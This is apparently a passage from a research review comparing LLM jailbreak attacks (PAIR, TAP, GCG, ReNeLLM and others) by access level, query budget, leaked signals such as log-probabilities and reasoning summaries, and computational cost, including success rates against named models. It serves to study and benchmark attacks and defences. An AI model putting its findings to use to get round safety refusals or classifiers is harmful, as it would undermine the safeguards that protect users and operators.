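- *DeepInception* needs feedback according to Xu and colleagues and is one-shot according to Zhou and colleagues. The former appear to group it with multi-round attacks. The latter treat it as a ready-made template and list an automated version, AutoInception, separately as iterative.
- *PAP* needs no feedback according to Xu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues list two versions, one that tries many prompts in parallel and one that is iterative.
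- *ArrAttack* uses a model trained to write attack prompts. Xu and colleagues say that it needs no feedback, and Zhou and colleagues' table calls it iterative. The text of their survey, however, cites it as an example of how to prepare one-shot attacks.

In the first two cases, both tables may be right about different versions of a method. In the third, a single survey contains both answers. The same happens with Geneshift, which Zhou and colleagues give as another example of one-shot preparation in their text but label iterative in their table. The inconsistency probably arises because these methods have a preparation phase with feedback and a delivery phase without it, and the coder has to decide which phase the label describes. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because all three researchers labelled every attack independently and then settled their differences.

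The categories are fairly reliable for methods with one obvious way of running and much less reliable for the rest. Hong and colleagues address this by recording each attack's settings, including the query budget and any helper model, and treating two results as comparable only if those settings match. They also found that comparisons between whole categories can depend on a single attack. On the open models they tested, attacks that used a language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage, but it reversed when they left out GPTFuzzer.

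Chu and colleagues sort 17 methods by how the attacker produces the prompt, and their categories do not correspond to access levels or interaction modes. *Human-based* attacks use prompts that people have shared online. *Obfuscation-based* attacks disguise the request. *Heuristic-based* attacks change a starting prompt by random search or a genetic algorithm, while *feedback-based* attacks use gradients or scores to guide the changes. *Fine-tuning-based* attacks train a model to write the prompt. *Parameter-based* attacks leave the question unchanged and alter the sampling.

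Their feedback-based category contains two white-box attacks, GCG and COLD, and two black-box ones, PAIR and TAP. The heuristic-based attacks are also iterative in the sense used here, because they too use the target's responses to decide which changes to keep. The two categories differ in how directly the feedback determines the next change.

### The correlation between search and iteration

Zhou and colleagues also report correlations between the weakness an attack exploits and the way it operates. They recorded each characteristic as present or absent for all 43 methods and computed Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which is 0 if two characteristics are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. One of the strongest correlations is between the iterative mode and what they call search-based implicit pattern attacks (*r* = 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.79). These attacks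 exploit habits that models learned from human writing, such as playing along with a role, and search for an effective combination as they run. They are less likely to be one-shot (*r* = −0.55), and their correlation with the parallel mode is weak and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.19).

In the published table, 23 of the 29 search-based methods are iterative, compared with two of the other 14. Those counts give a correlation of 0.62, slightly higher than the reported 0.57. Moving one iterative method out of the search-based group would lower the correlation to 0.57, so one doubtful label can shift the result by 0.05.

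Zhou and colleagues caution that a sample of 43 methods is too small to detect weaker associations, and that the methods aren't independent, because later work often builds on a few influential predecessors. They therefore present the correlations as tendencies in current research, not as general laws. The result didn't depend on any one method, since the correlation stayed between 0.55 and 0.61 when they left out each in turn.

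An attack that searches while it runs needs feedback on its progress, usually from the target, so a high correlation between search-based and iterative attacks is expected from the definitions alone. The exceptions are more informative, such as the transfer version of AutoDAN, which is search-based but one-shot because the search took place on another model.

The correlation also concerns the exploited weakness, so it is not direct evidence about access. The closest result on access is a negative correlation between search-based attacks and closed targets (*r* = −0.38), which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that closed models may return too little information to guide a search.

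### Does access determine mode?

The case for access determining interaction mode is that attackers who can see a model's internals can measure their progress precisely and will use that measure to improve the prompt round by round. Without that access, the argument goes, attackers have nothing to guide revisions and have to send a finished prompt.

Attackers can iterate against closed models, as PAIR, TAP and more than half of the black-box attacks in Xu and colleagues' table show. Iteration may be slower because these models return less information, and the next section looks at how much each kind of signal helps.

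The claim that white-box attacks are iterative is closer to true, but it has exceptions. Generation Exploitation is a white-box attack that doesn't revise its prompt, and an attacker who has fine-tuned a model can make a harmful request directly. NIST describes an early white-box attack on image classifiers, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, that takes a single gradient step. It is still iterative by a strict reading, because the attacker uses the original image's gradient to choose the altered one. But the sequence has only two inputs, so white-box access doesn't imply a long search.

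Almost by definition, an attack is iterative toward a system if the attacker uses a signal the system returned for one prompt to choose the next. Gradients and log-probabilities can therefore guide a prompt only through iteration toward the model that supplied them. If a paper describes an attack as both one-shot and guided by log-probabilities, the log-probabilities must have come from a system other than the target, and it is worth checking which one.

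Access also affects which mode is worth using. Attackers with a copy of the weights have every reason to keep searching, while those facing a hosted service have reason to search elsewhere and send only the result. Attackers with a large budget, or whose target service isn't closely monitored, can still search on the service itself.

Access to the weights seems to help attackers only if they use it. Hong and colleagues ran the same black-box attacks against six hosted models and five open ones, and the attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 20.4% of cases on the hosted models and 21.2% on the open ones. The models differed in many other respects, so the similar rates may be partly a coincidence, but they provide no evidence that the open models were more vulnerable to black-box attacks.

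## How much each answer tells the attacker

Access determines which signals an attacker can receive, and some signals reveal much more than others. Information theory measures such differences in bits.

### Bits per query

Suppose an attacker knows that a chatbot uses one of two filters, A or B, and considers them equally likely. The attacker sends a test message that filter A blocks 90% of the time and filter B 10% of the time. Before the test, the attacker's uncertainty is one bit, as with a fair coin toss. If the chatbot blocks the message, the probability of filter A rises to 90%. The remaining uncertainty is *h*(0.1), where

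*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the binary entropy. That comes to 0.469 bits, and the same amount remains if the message gets through, so the test removes 0.531 bits. This reduction is the *mutual information* between the hidden property *T* (which filter the chatbot uses) and the signal *Z* (whether it blocks the message), written *I*(*Z*; *T*). It would be a full bit if filter A always blocked the message and filter B never did, and zero if both blocked it equally often.

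Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to measure how much a model leaks each time it answers. They claim that an attacker who tolerates a failure rate of ε needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

queries, and that a good adaptive strategy needs few more. By this formula, halving the leak doubles the number of queries. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% also only doubles it. If the formula holds, a provider could calculate how much easier an attack becomes with each extra signal that its service returns.

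### Measurements on seven models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Besides jailbreaks, they tried to recover hidden system prompts and texts that a model had been trained to forget. They compared four levels of disclosure: the answer text alone, the text with log-probabilities, the text with the model's reasoning, and all three. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries. To estimate how much information leaked per query, they trained a small network to relate the signals from each query to whether the attempt had succeeded.

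Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred with log-probabilities, and a few dozen with visible reasoning.

They then plotted queries against leaked bits on logarithmic axes and fitted straight lines. A slope of −1 means doubling the leak halves the number of queries, and a slope of 0 means the leak makes no difference. For adaptive attacks, the average slope for each model was between −1.03 and −0.97. For non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the target's answers when choosing prompts, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. At those extremes, doubling the leak corresponds to about a fifth fewer queries or a fifth more.

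Kaneko and Baldwin report that no model's adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but one of their *p*-values for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With seven models and three tasks, chance alone would produce about one such result, so the exception is weak evidence against the pattern.

In a further test, making the models' answers less random shrank the leak and increased the number of queries the attacks needed, again with slopes near −1.

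### Checking the theorem on the two filters

The two-filter example is simple enough to test the claimed minimum. The table shows how many queries an attacker needs to identify the filter with at most a 1% chance of error. It compares the claimed minimum with two other figures, explained below.

| How often A and B block | Bits per query | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Average for a sequential test |
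|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.531 | 13 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.029 | 229 | 32 | 59 |

The first row is a counterexample to the formula. If filter A always blocks the message and filter B never does, one query identifies the filter with certainty, but the formula gives seven.

The error is in the last steps of the printed proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a property with two equally likely values, it gives

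*N* · *I* ≥ 1 − *h*(ε).

The right-hand side approaches 1 as ε shrinks but never exceeds it, because the attacker starts out missing only one bit. The proof correctly shows that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), but then uses log₂(1/ε) as the amount the attacker has to learn. At a 1% failure rate, the attacker would have to learn 6.6 bits about a one-bit property.

Sequential testing does justify the logarithm when each answer is weak evidence. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the evidence from each answer and stops when one explanation is far enough ahead. In the last row of the table, the attacker counts blocked and unblocked messages and stops when one count leads by 12. Each tenfold cut in the tolerated error ε requires a longer lead and adds about 28 queries on average, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. With perfect evidence,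 as in the first row, a stricter error limit adds no queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test to argue that attackers can get close to their minimum number of queries, but here the test needs only about a quarter of that minimum of 229. They assume the average evidence per answer is at most twice the mutual information, but for weak signals it is about four times the mutual information. Even an attacker who had to fix the number of queries in advance would need only about 130.

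The claimed minimum holds for some other targets, such as a hidden system prompt. The prompt could be worded in an enormous number of ways, so the attacker has to learn many bits to recover it. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum above log₂(1/ε)/*I*, so the formula is correct but loose.

The measured slopes can't support the logarithm for jailbreaks, because any rule in which the number of queries equals a constant divided by *I* predicts a slope of −1, including the corrected inequality. To test the logarithm, researchers would have to vary the tolerated failure rate and see how the number of queries changes.

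### Looking for a prompt instead of a fact

Even a corrected theorem would describe a different task from jailbreaking. The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to infer a hidden property, such as which filter is running. A jailbreaker needs to find a prompt that works, and can usually tell whether the last one did.

A four-digit combination lock shows the difference. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the average falls to 22. In both cases the thief knows for certain after each try whether the lock has opened, but the clicks also show what to try next. For a jailbreaker, too, the information that matters is which prompts might work.

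Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much the disclosed information reveals about whether an attack succeeded. For jailbreaks, they define success by a moderation classifier's verdict on the target's reply, and all four levels of disclosure include that reply. Someone who could read the text perfectly would already know the verdict, so extra signals could not increase the true mutual information. Yet their estimates rose by about half a bit when they added log-probabilities or reasoning. One likely reason is that their small network couldn't extract everything from the text. The estimates may still track how easily an attacker can see progress, but that isn't the quantity in the theorem.

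The savings in queries are better evidence than the theorem, and for log-probabilities the mechanism is fairly clear. Kaneko and Baldwin's version of GCG keeps the changes that make accepting words more likely in the reply and refusing words less likely. An attacker with access to log-probabilities can read those likelihoods directly instead of estimating them from many sampled answers. Detecting by sampling that a revision has raised the chance of a compliant opening from 1% to 2%, for example, would take more than a thousand answers to each version.

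The saving from visible reasoning is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning by default, but GPT-4o mini and the OLMo 2 models had to be asked to think step by step. That request changes how the target behaves as well as what the attacker sees, so some of the saving may have come from models being easier to jailbreak when they wrote out their reasoning.

The comparison between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks has a similar problem, because the two used different algorithms. The non-adaptive attack asked the target model to paraphrase the original request, and repeated this until an attempt succeeded or the budget ran out. The adaptive attacks were GCG and PAIR, which try to find wording that the target will accept. They would probably need fewer queries than paraphrasing even if their feedback were useless.

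The flat slopes of the non-adaptive attack also follow largely from its design. It never uses the log-probabilities or the reasoning, so disclosing them can't improve its prompts. A cleaner experiment would run PAIR twice with the same attacker model, once with the target's real answers and once with answers to unrelated prompts. The difference in the number of queries would measure the value of the feedback.

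### What the large providers return in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now withhold raw reasoning from users of their hosted models, and OpenAI and Google have also restricted log-probabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings that request log-probabilities when the model's reasoning is on. Reasoning can't be switched off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they return no log-probabilities. It can be switched off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so an attacker can presumably still get log-probabilities from them that way. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't let users switch reasoning off either. The GPT-6 rule also covers the usual controls over randomness, so attackers can't vary these while reasoning is on.

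*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025 as a way for developers to see why a model preferred one word to another. A developer later asked why newer models had stopped returning them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread started by J_Kvt on Google's forum. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic's service already lacked log-probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it.

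For reasoning, all three companies offer summaries:

- OpenAI provides them only on request, and may first require an organisation to verify its identity.
- Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, describes a similar option without mentioning verification.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summaries, and current Claude models leave them out by default.

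Each company also returns an encrypted record of the reasoning. Developers can't read it, but they can send it back so that the model can continue from it.

Kaneko and Baldwin gave their attackers the reasoning itself, so their figure of a few dozen queries may not apply to services that show only a summary. A summary could hide the detail that an attacker needs, or it could reveal why the model refused. Their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

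Providers still return some signals besides the text. OpenAI and Google report how many tokens (words or word fragments) the model used for reasoning. Some Claude models may refuse a request to write their internal reasoning into the answer, and Anthropic labels these refusals with a specific category. Honest developers can use the label to see what to fix, but attackers can also use it to see which rule their request triggered. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that output may pause for several seconds while classifiers for cyber and biological misuse review it. A pause could therefore be a sign that an answer is under review, though a slow network could also cause one.

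Developers of openly released models can't withhold these signals. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models produce their raw chain of thought, which its hosted models do not offer "for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

### Better feedback from the same text

Restricting access to log-probabilities and reasoning has little effect on attacks that use only the target's answers. An attacker can also learn more from those answers by judging them in more detail. A detailed judgment may keep information that a cruder one would discard, though it can't add information about the target that the answer doesn't contain. PAIR's judge reduces each answer to a yes or no, and TAP's to a score from 1 to 10.

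In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a judge that estimates whether the target engaged with the request and how relevant, specific and complete its answer was. Their attack, JSB, uses these estimates to decide what to change next. They compared it with three earlier methods, giving all four the same attacker model and number of target calls. A separate classifier decided which answers counted as successes. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which each method succeeded within ten calls.

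| Target | JSB | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, average | 84.4 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78 | 67 | 39 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 | 62 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

JSB beat TAP by four requests on each of the Gemini and Claude models, which could be chance. But JSB came first in all 13 combinations of target and request set that Tan and colleagues tested, so its overall advantage is unlikely to be luck. All the targets were small or lightweight models, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

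The value of further answers depended on the target. On the open models, increasing the budget from 10 to 40 calls raised JSB's average success rate only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB's rate was 14% after five calls, 19% after ten and 31% after 40. TAP reached 25% on that model with 40 calls, more than JSB did with ten, so in this case a larger budget made up for cruder feedback.

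It isn't clear how much of JSB's advantage comes from learning from earlier answers. With five calls, it led the best alternative by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models. JSB runs six searches in parallel, and if its calls rotate among them, none of the first six prompts depends on an earlier answer. Its early lead would then have to come from better starting prompts or from better selection, since JSB submits for final grading the prompt its judge rates highest. JSB also switches between prepared strategies, so it differs from the other methods in more than its judge.

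The judge also affects how many calls the attacker makes, because JSB stops once the judge scores an answer above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased success on the open models from 83.2% to 90.6%, but nearly doubled the average number of calls, from 6.7 to 13.0. At 0.9, the average rose to 22.3 calls with no further gain in success. The extra calls went to improving answers that the separate classifier would already have accepted, or to requests that never succeeded.

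A test with a weaker attacker model gives some evidence that detailed feedback helps. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna as the attacker model, JSB's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. A weak attacker model may have trouble identifying why an answer fell short, and JSB's judge supplies part of that explanation. The prepared strategies could also have helped the weaker model, though, and the test covered only one target.

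## Counting queries, computation and success together

Tan and colleagues gave JSB and three older methods the same number of target calls, so the four could be compared. Most published success rates lack that control. For example, Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR 90 queries per request, and it succeeded on 88% of requests to the open model Vicuna. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reports 17% for PAIR on Vicuna with 20 iterations, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports 34% with at most nine responses.

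The budget can't fully explain the difference, because nine responses produced a higher rate than twenty iterations. The three tests also differ in the attacker model, the judge and the version of Vicuna. The judge alone can change the rate greatly. The 34% comes from a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, but the rate in the same experiment is 96% if every answer without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success.

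Nguyen and colleagues also compared two attacks on Vicuna under different response budgets. When a method that repeatedly rephrases the request could draw up to 25 responses and DeepInception, a fixed template, got one, the rephrasing method's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When both could draw up to five, it was 50 points lower. The researchers met the five-response limit by cutting the rephrasing method from five separate searches to one, so the reversal reflects a narrower search as well as a smaller budget.

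Even an attacker with no method gains from sending more queries. Llama 2 refused all 50 harmful requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once, unmodified. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests. Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, since the responses included incoherent and unrelated text. If the judge scored all 100 responses to each request and its errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.7% per response would be enough to produce the 50%.

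### Success within a fixed number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every attack the same maximum number of target calls, *B*. For *n* requests, let *s*ᵢ(*B*) be 1 if the attack succeeds on request *i* within *B* calls, and 0 if not. Then

ASR@*B* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*B*).

Let *c*ᵢ(*B*) be the number of the call that first succeeds, or *B* if none does. The average target calls are

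ATC = (1/*n*) Σ *c*ᵢ(*B*).

A request uses call *b* + 1 only if its first *b* calls all failed, so the two measures are linked:

ATC = Σ (1 − ASR@*b*), summed over *b* from 0 to *B* − 1, with ASR@0 = 0.

Average target calls (ATC) is the area above the curve of success against budget. Two attacks can have the same ASR@3 of 60% but different ATCs. If one reaches 60% on the first call and the other only on the third, their ATCs are 1.8 and 3.

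Target calls include answers that a filter blocks and any calls an attack uses to warm up. The protocol separately counts *attacker calls*, the answers generated by the attacker model. It does not count calls to the judge, and it stops an attack at the first answer the judge accepts. This assumes the attacker can tell immediately, without further calls, that a prompt has worked.

Counting each failure as the full budget also lets readers check published figures. An attack that succeeds on 3% of requests within 100 calls must average at least 97 calls. One of the paper's supplementary tables lists GPTFuzzer with a 3% success rate and an average of 61.4 calls on one target. Those figures can't both be right, and a few other supplementary entries have the same problem. All the figures in the main table pass this check.

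*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation differently. Its "ASR@4" is the share of requests for which the judge gave an answer at least 4 points out of 5, so the 4 is a score threshold, not a number of calls.

### Eleven attacks with the same 100 calls

He and colleagues ran 11 existing attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 100 target calls per request. Three attacks use fixed templates, one is repeated sampling with random changes to the letters of the prompt, and seven use an attacker model. The researchers used the same small attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B, for all seven and had Llama Guard 4 judge the answers. They set the targets' randomness to zero, so the variety in repeated sampling came entirely from the changes to the prompt.

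Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP's tree search had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. After 100 calls, repeated sampling was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Which method looks better in a paper therefore depends on the number of calls at which it compares them.

The final gap is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against giving much weight to small differences at a single budget. But the same crossing appears in their results, averaged over five target models, on JailbreakBench, a separate set of 100 requests. For five of the attacks, the table gives the percentage of requests on which each had succeeded by each budget.

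| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Repeated sampling | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |

TAP and repeated sampling reach the same success rate at 30 calls. TAP may fall behind because it keeps only the ten best prompts in each round, which helps at first but can leave it with variations of a few ideas. Repeated sampling doesn't narrow its prompts this way, but it also can't improve on earlier attempts.

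The averages hide large differences between targets. On GPT-4o with the HarmBench requests, TAP had a success rate of 85.0%, compared with 54.5% for repeated sampling. On gpt-oss-120b, repeated sampling reached 71.0% and TAP only 22.5%. He et al. suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo did poorly on the gpt-oss models because their refusals are worded almost identically, which gives an attack that learns from responses little information to use. The same explanation would apply to TAP.

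ReNeLLM clearly performs best in the comparison, and it is doubtful that feedback contributes to its success. Its attacker model may rewrite a prompt several times before the target receives it, and its first call, which had no earlier answers to use, succeeded on 40.4% of requests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns published attacks into runnable code, classifies ReNeLLM as stochastic sampling, its term for repeated sampling. If that is right, the best method is repeated sampling with well-prepared prompts.

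Equal budgets can also be unfair. The original PAIR experiments ran 30 short lines of refinement, and found that the attacker model got stuck in very long ones. He et al. allow PAIR up to 100 iterations, each building on the one before, which looks like a single long line. PAIR's weak result at 100 calls may therefore reflect that choice more than PAIR itself. Fang et al. instead kept each attack's published settings, because a common budget might push a method away from the conditions it was designed for, so their main results compare attacks with unequal budgets.

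### From one call to twenty

Some one-shot attacks do very well on weak targets. One of CodeAttack's eight templates succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with one call per request. TAP achieved about the same rate with five calls, and neither PAIR nor repeated sampling reached it within ten. If He and colleagues picked the best template after seeing the results, an attacker who had to choose beforehand would do somewhat worse. Trying all eight templates in a fixed order raised the rate to 95.5%.

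He et al. also tested three commercial models, which gave different results: GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026. None is still its company's strongest model. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench requests on which four existing methods succeeded within 20 calls, or within eight for the templates.

| Method | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
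|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, eight templates | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Repeated sampling | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| TAP | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| ReNeLLM | 31 | 54 | 21 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-4o was the judge here and only its highest score counted as a success. That standard can leave out a lot of partial help. The answers TAP got from Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.58 out of 1 on a separate harmfulness scale, although only 43% of requests counted as successes.

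TAP uses feedback from the target, and its average success rate on these three models rose from 3.7% with one call to 35.0% with 20. ReNeLLM's rose from 4.7% to 35.3% over the same range. If ReNeLLM doesn't learn from the target, extra calls can produce an improvement of this size without feedback. The two methods did best on different models, so their similar averages over three targets are weak evidence that they are equally good.

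*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports results by refinement step for newer models. TAP's first step produced 364 of its 670 successes (54%) against Claude Fable 5.1, close to the 52% against Fable 5. By the third step, TAP was producing few new successes. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, a persuasive rewriting method with no refinement steps.

The study correctly concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns, but this pattern is weak evidence about whether feedback helps. Repeated sampling, which uses no feedback, also produces fewer new successes once the easy requests have succeeded. A step of TAP can also include several target calls, so a success at the first step may have taken more than one call.

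### The trade between target calls and attacker calls

ReNeLLM reduces target calls by making more attacker calls. To reach 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B with the JailbreakBench requests, it needed a budget of one target call per request and made an average of 17.5 attacker calls. TAP needed a budget of eight target calls and made an average of 16.6 attacker calls. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and made an average of 7.1 attacker calls.

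At 90% success the difference is larger. ReNeLLM needed a budget of four target calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and 20.0 attacker calls. PAIR didn't reach 90% within 100 target calls.

Which method is cheaper depends on what the attacker pays to use each model. Attackers who run an open model on their own hardware may hardly notice another 20 calls to it, but 80 more calls to a commercial target cost money and can attract the operator's attention. Attackers who rent a strong model to break a small, unmonitored one would have the opposite preference. He and colleagues therefore report the two counts separately. They acknowledge that neither count includes prompt length, the price per call or the work people put into writing templates. Their protocol doesn't yet cover conversations, where earlier results showed that the number of permitted calls also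 matters a great deal.

### Cost per success

An attack that uses few calls but rarely works may be worse value than one that uses many and usually works. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, combine the two by dividing the average budget spent per request by the success rate. With target calls as the unit, this is

cost per success = ATC / ASR@*B*.

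The number of calls per success equals the total number of calls divided by the number of requests answered. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP averaged 16.2 calls per request and succeeded on 91.5% of the HarmBench requests, or about 18 calls per success. Repeated sampling averaged 27.4 calls and succeeded on 96.0%, or about 29 calls per success. TAP therefore needs fewer calls per success even at this budget, where its success rate is lower.

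The next table applies the formula to Fair-ASR's results for all five targets, with a budget of 100 calls.

| Target | TAP | Repeated sampling | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 29 | 36 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 25 | 44 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 106 | 40 | 170 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 381 | 86 | 258 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 118 | 37 | 3.9 |

The number of calls TAP needs varies by a factor of more than 30 between targets. Much of this variation comes from requests that never succeed. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, where TAP failed on only 17 of 200 requests, those failures took 100 calls each and account for 1,700 of the 3,240 total. The 183 successes took about 8.4 calls each.

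The number of calls per success therefore depends on the tester's cap on calls per request. In the JailbreakBench results, averaged over the five targets, TAP succeeded on 16.4% of requests with a cap of one call, or 6.1 calls per success. With a cap of 100, it used 54 calls per success. With TAP, an attacker who would accept an answer to any of the requests uses fewer calls per success by trying each request once, but an attacker who needs one particular answer has to run the longer search. PAIR shows the opposite trend, falling from 125 calls per success with a cap of one to 101 with a cap of 100, because its first prompt hardly ever works. Calls per success are comparable only when measured at the same cap.

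Miah and colleagues use the measure to test their defence, dividing the cost with the defence by the cost without it. Their results for AutoDAN-Turbo, with up to ten attempts per request, show why this ratio can be more informative than a success rate.

| Target | Success within 3 | Within 5 | Within 10 | Average attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
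| The same with the defence | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 8.0 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| The same with the defence | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.2 | 55 |

On Llama, the defence cuts the attacker's success rate within ten attempts by a factor of 2.4 and makes each success take more than five times as much effort.

The ratio becomes unreliable when successes are rare. The paper's most striking figure, a 122-fold increase in cost for the ICON attack, is based on two successes in 120 test requests (1.7%). An earlier version of the defence let through three requests, and the increase was 83-fold. The one extra success accounts for nearly all of that difference. With no successes, the cost would be infinite.

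Miah and colleagues also measure effort in turns for Crescendo, independent attempts for ActorAttack and search iterations for Chain of Attack. These units are adequate for comparing two defences against the same attack, but they don't show whether a tenfold increase for one attack adds more target calls than a fivefold increase for another.

### Computation

One call can take far more computation than another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. They borrow the idea from older security research, which rates a system by its *work factor*, the computation an attacker needs to break it.

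A model with *N* parameters takes an estimated 2*NL* FLOPs to process *L* tokens in one pass. Suppose the target and the judge both have eight billion parameters. Writing an answer of 250 tokens then takes about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs), and judging it takes about 32 TFLOPs if the judge reads 2,000 tokens. One step of GCG adds the equivalent of 131 passes over a string of roughly 100 tokens, or about 210 TFLOPs. A step that only sends a ready-made template therefore uses about 36 TFLOPs and a GCG step about 246, although each counts as one step.

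Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a *risk-compute curve*, which shows the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far. They summarise the curve by the computation at which an attack first reaches 50% success. They tested GCG, PAIR and a form of repeated sampling that picks one of eight templates at random at each step. Each attack got up to ten steps on each of the 200 HarmBench requests. Each table cell gives the success rate after ten steps and then the TFLOPs needed to reach 50%.

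| Target | Random templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99%; 8.2 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90%; 25.7 | 79%; 72.4 | 54%; 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; never |

On Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, PAIR had a higher success rate than random templates after ten steps, but the templates reached 50% success with less computation. Unlike random templates, PAIR runs an attacker model at every step.

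The published totals are hard to reconcile with the formula. An eight-billion-parameter judge that reads about 2,000 tokens should use around 32 TFLOPs on the first step alone, yet many of the totals are lower. The comparisons between attacks are probably more reliable than the totals.

Larger models also look more robust on this measure simply because they take more computation to run. Between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, the computation GCG needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold. The larger model is about 15 times the size, so each pass takes about 15 times as much computation, and most of the increase would have occurred even if the model had been no harder to break. Some of the increase reflects greater robustness, since GCG's success rate also fell from 99% to 73%. For random templates, the computation rose only 2.8-fold and the success rate barely changed.

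The curves can cross for defences as well as for attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Against PAIR, the original model held up better at low computation and the safety-trained one at high computation, where the attack's final success rate was 75% against the safety-trained model and 98% against the original. The extra training made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%.

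Proponents of measuring attacks in FLOPs argue that the number doesn't depend on the hardware and that anyone can convert it into energy, time or money. He et al. object that outsiders generally can't know how much computation a closed model uses, and that two attacks with equal FLOPs may differ greatly in how visible they are to the target's operator. The second objection seems stronger for this topic. A GCG search on the attacker's own copy of a model could use as many FLOPs as a long series of queries to a commercial service, but the operator would see only the queries.

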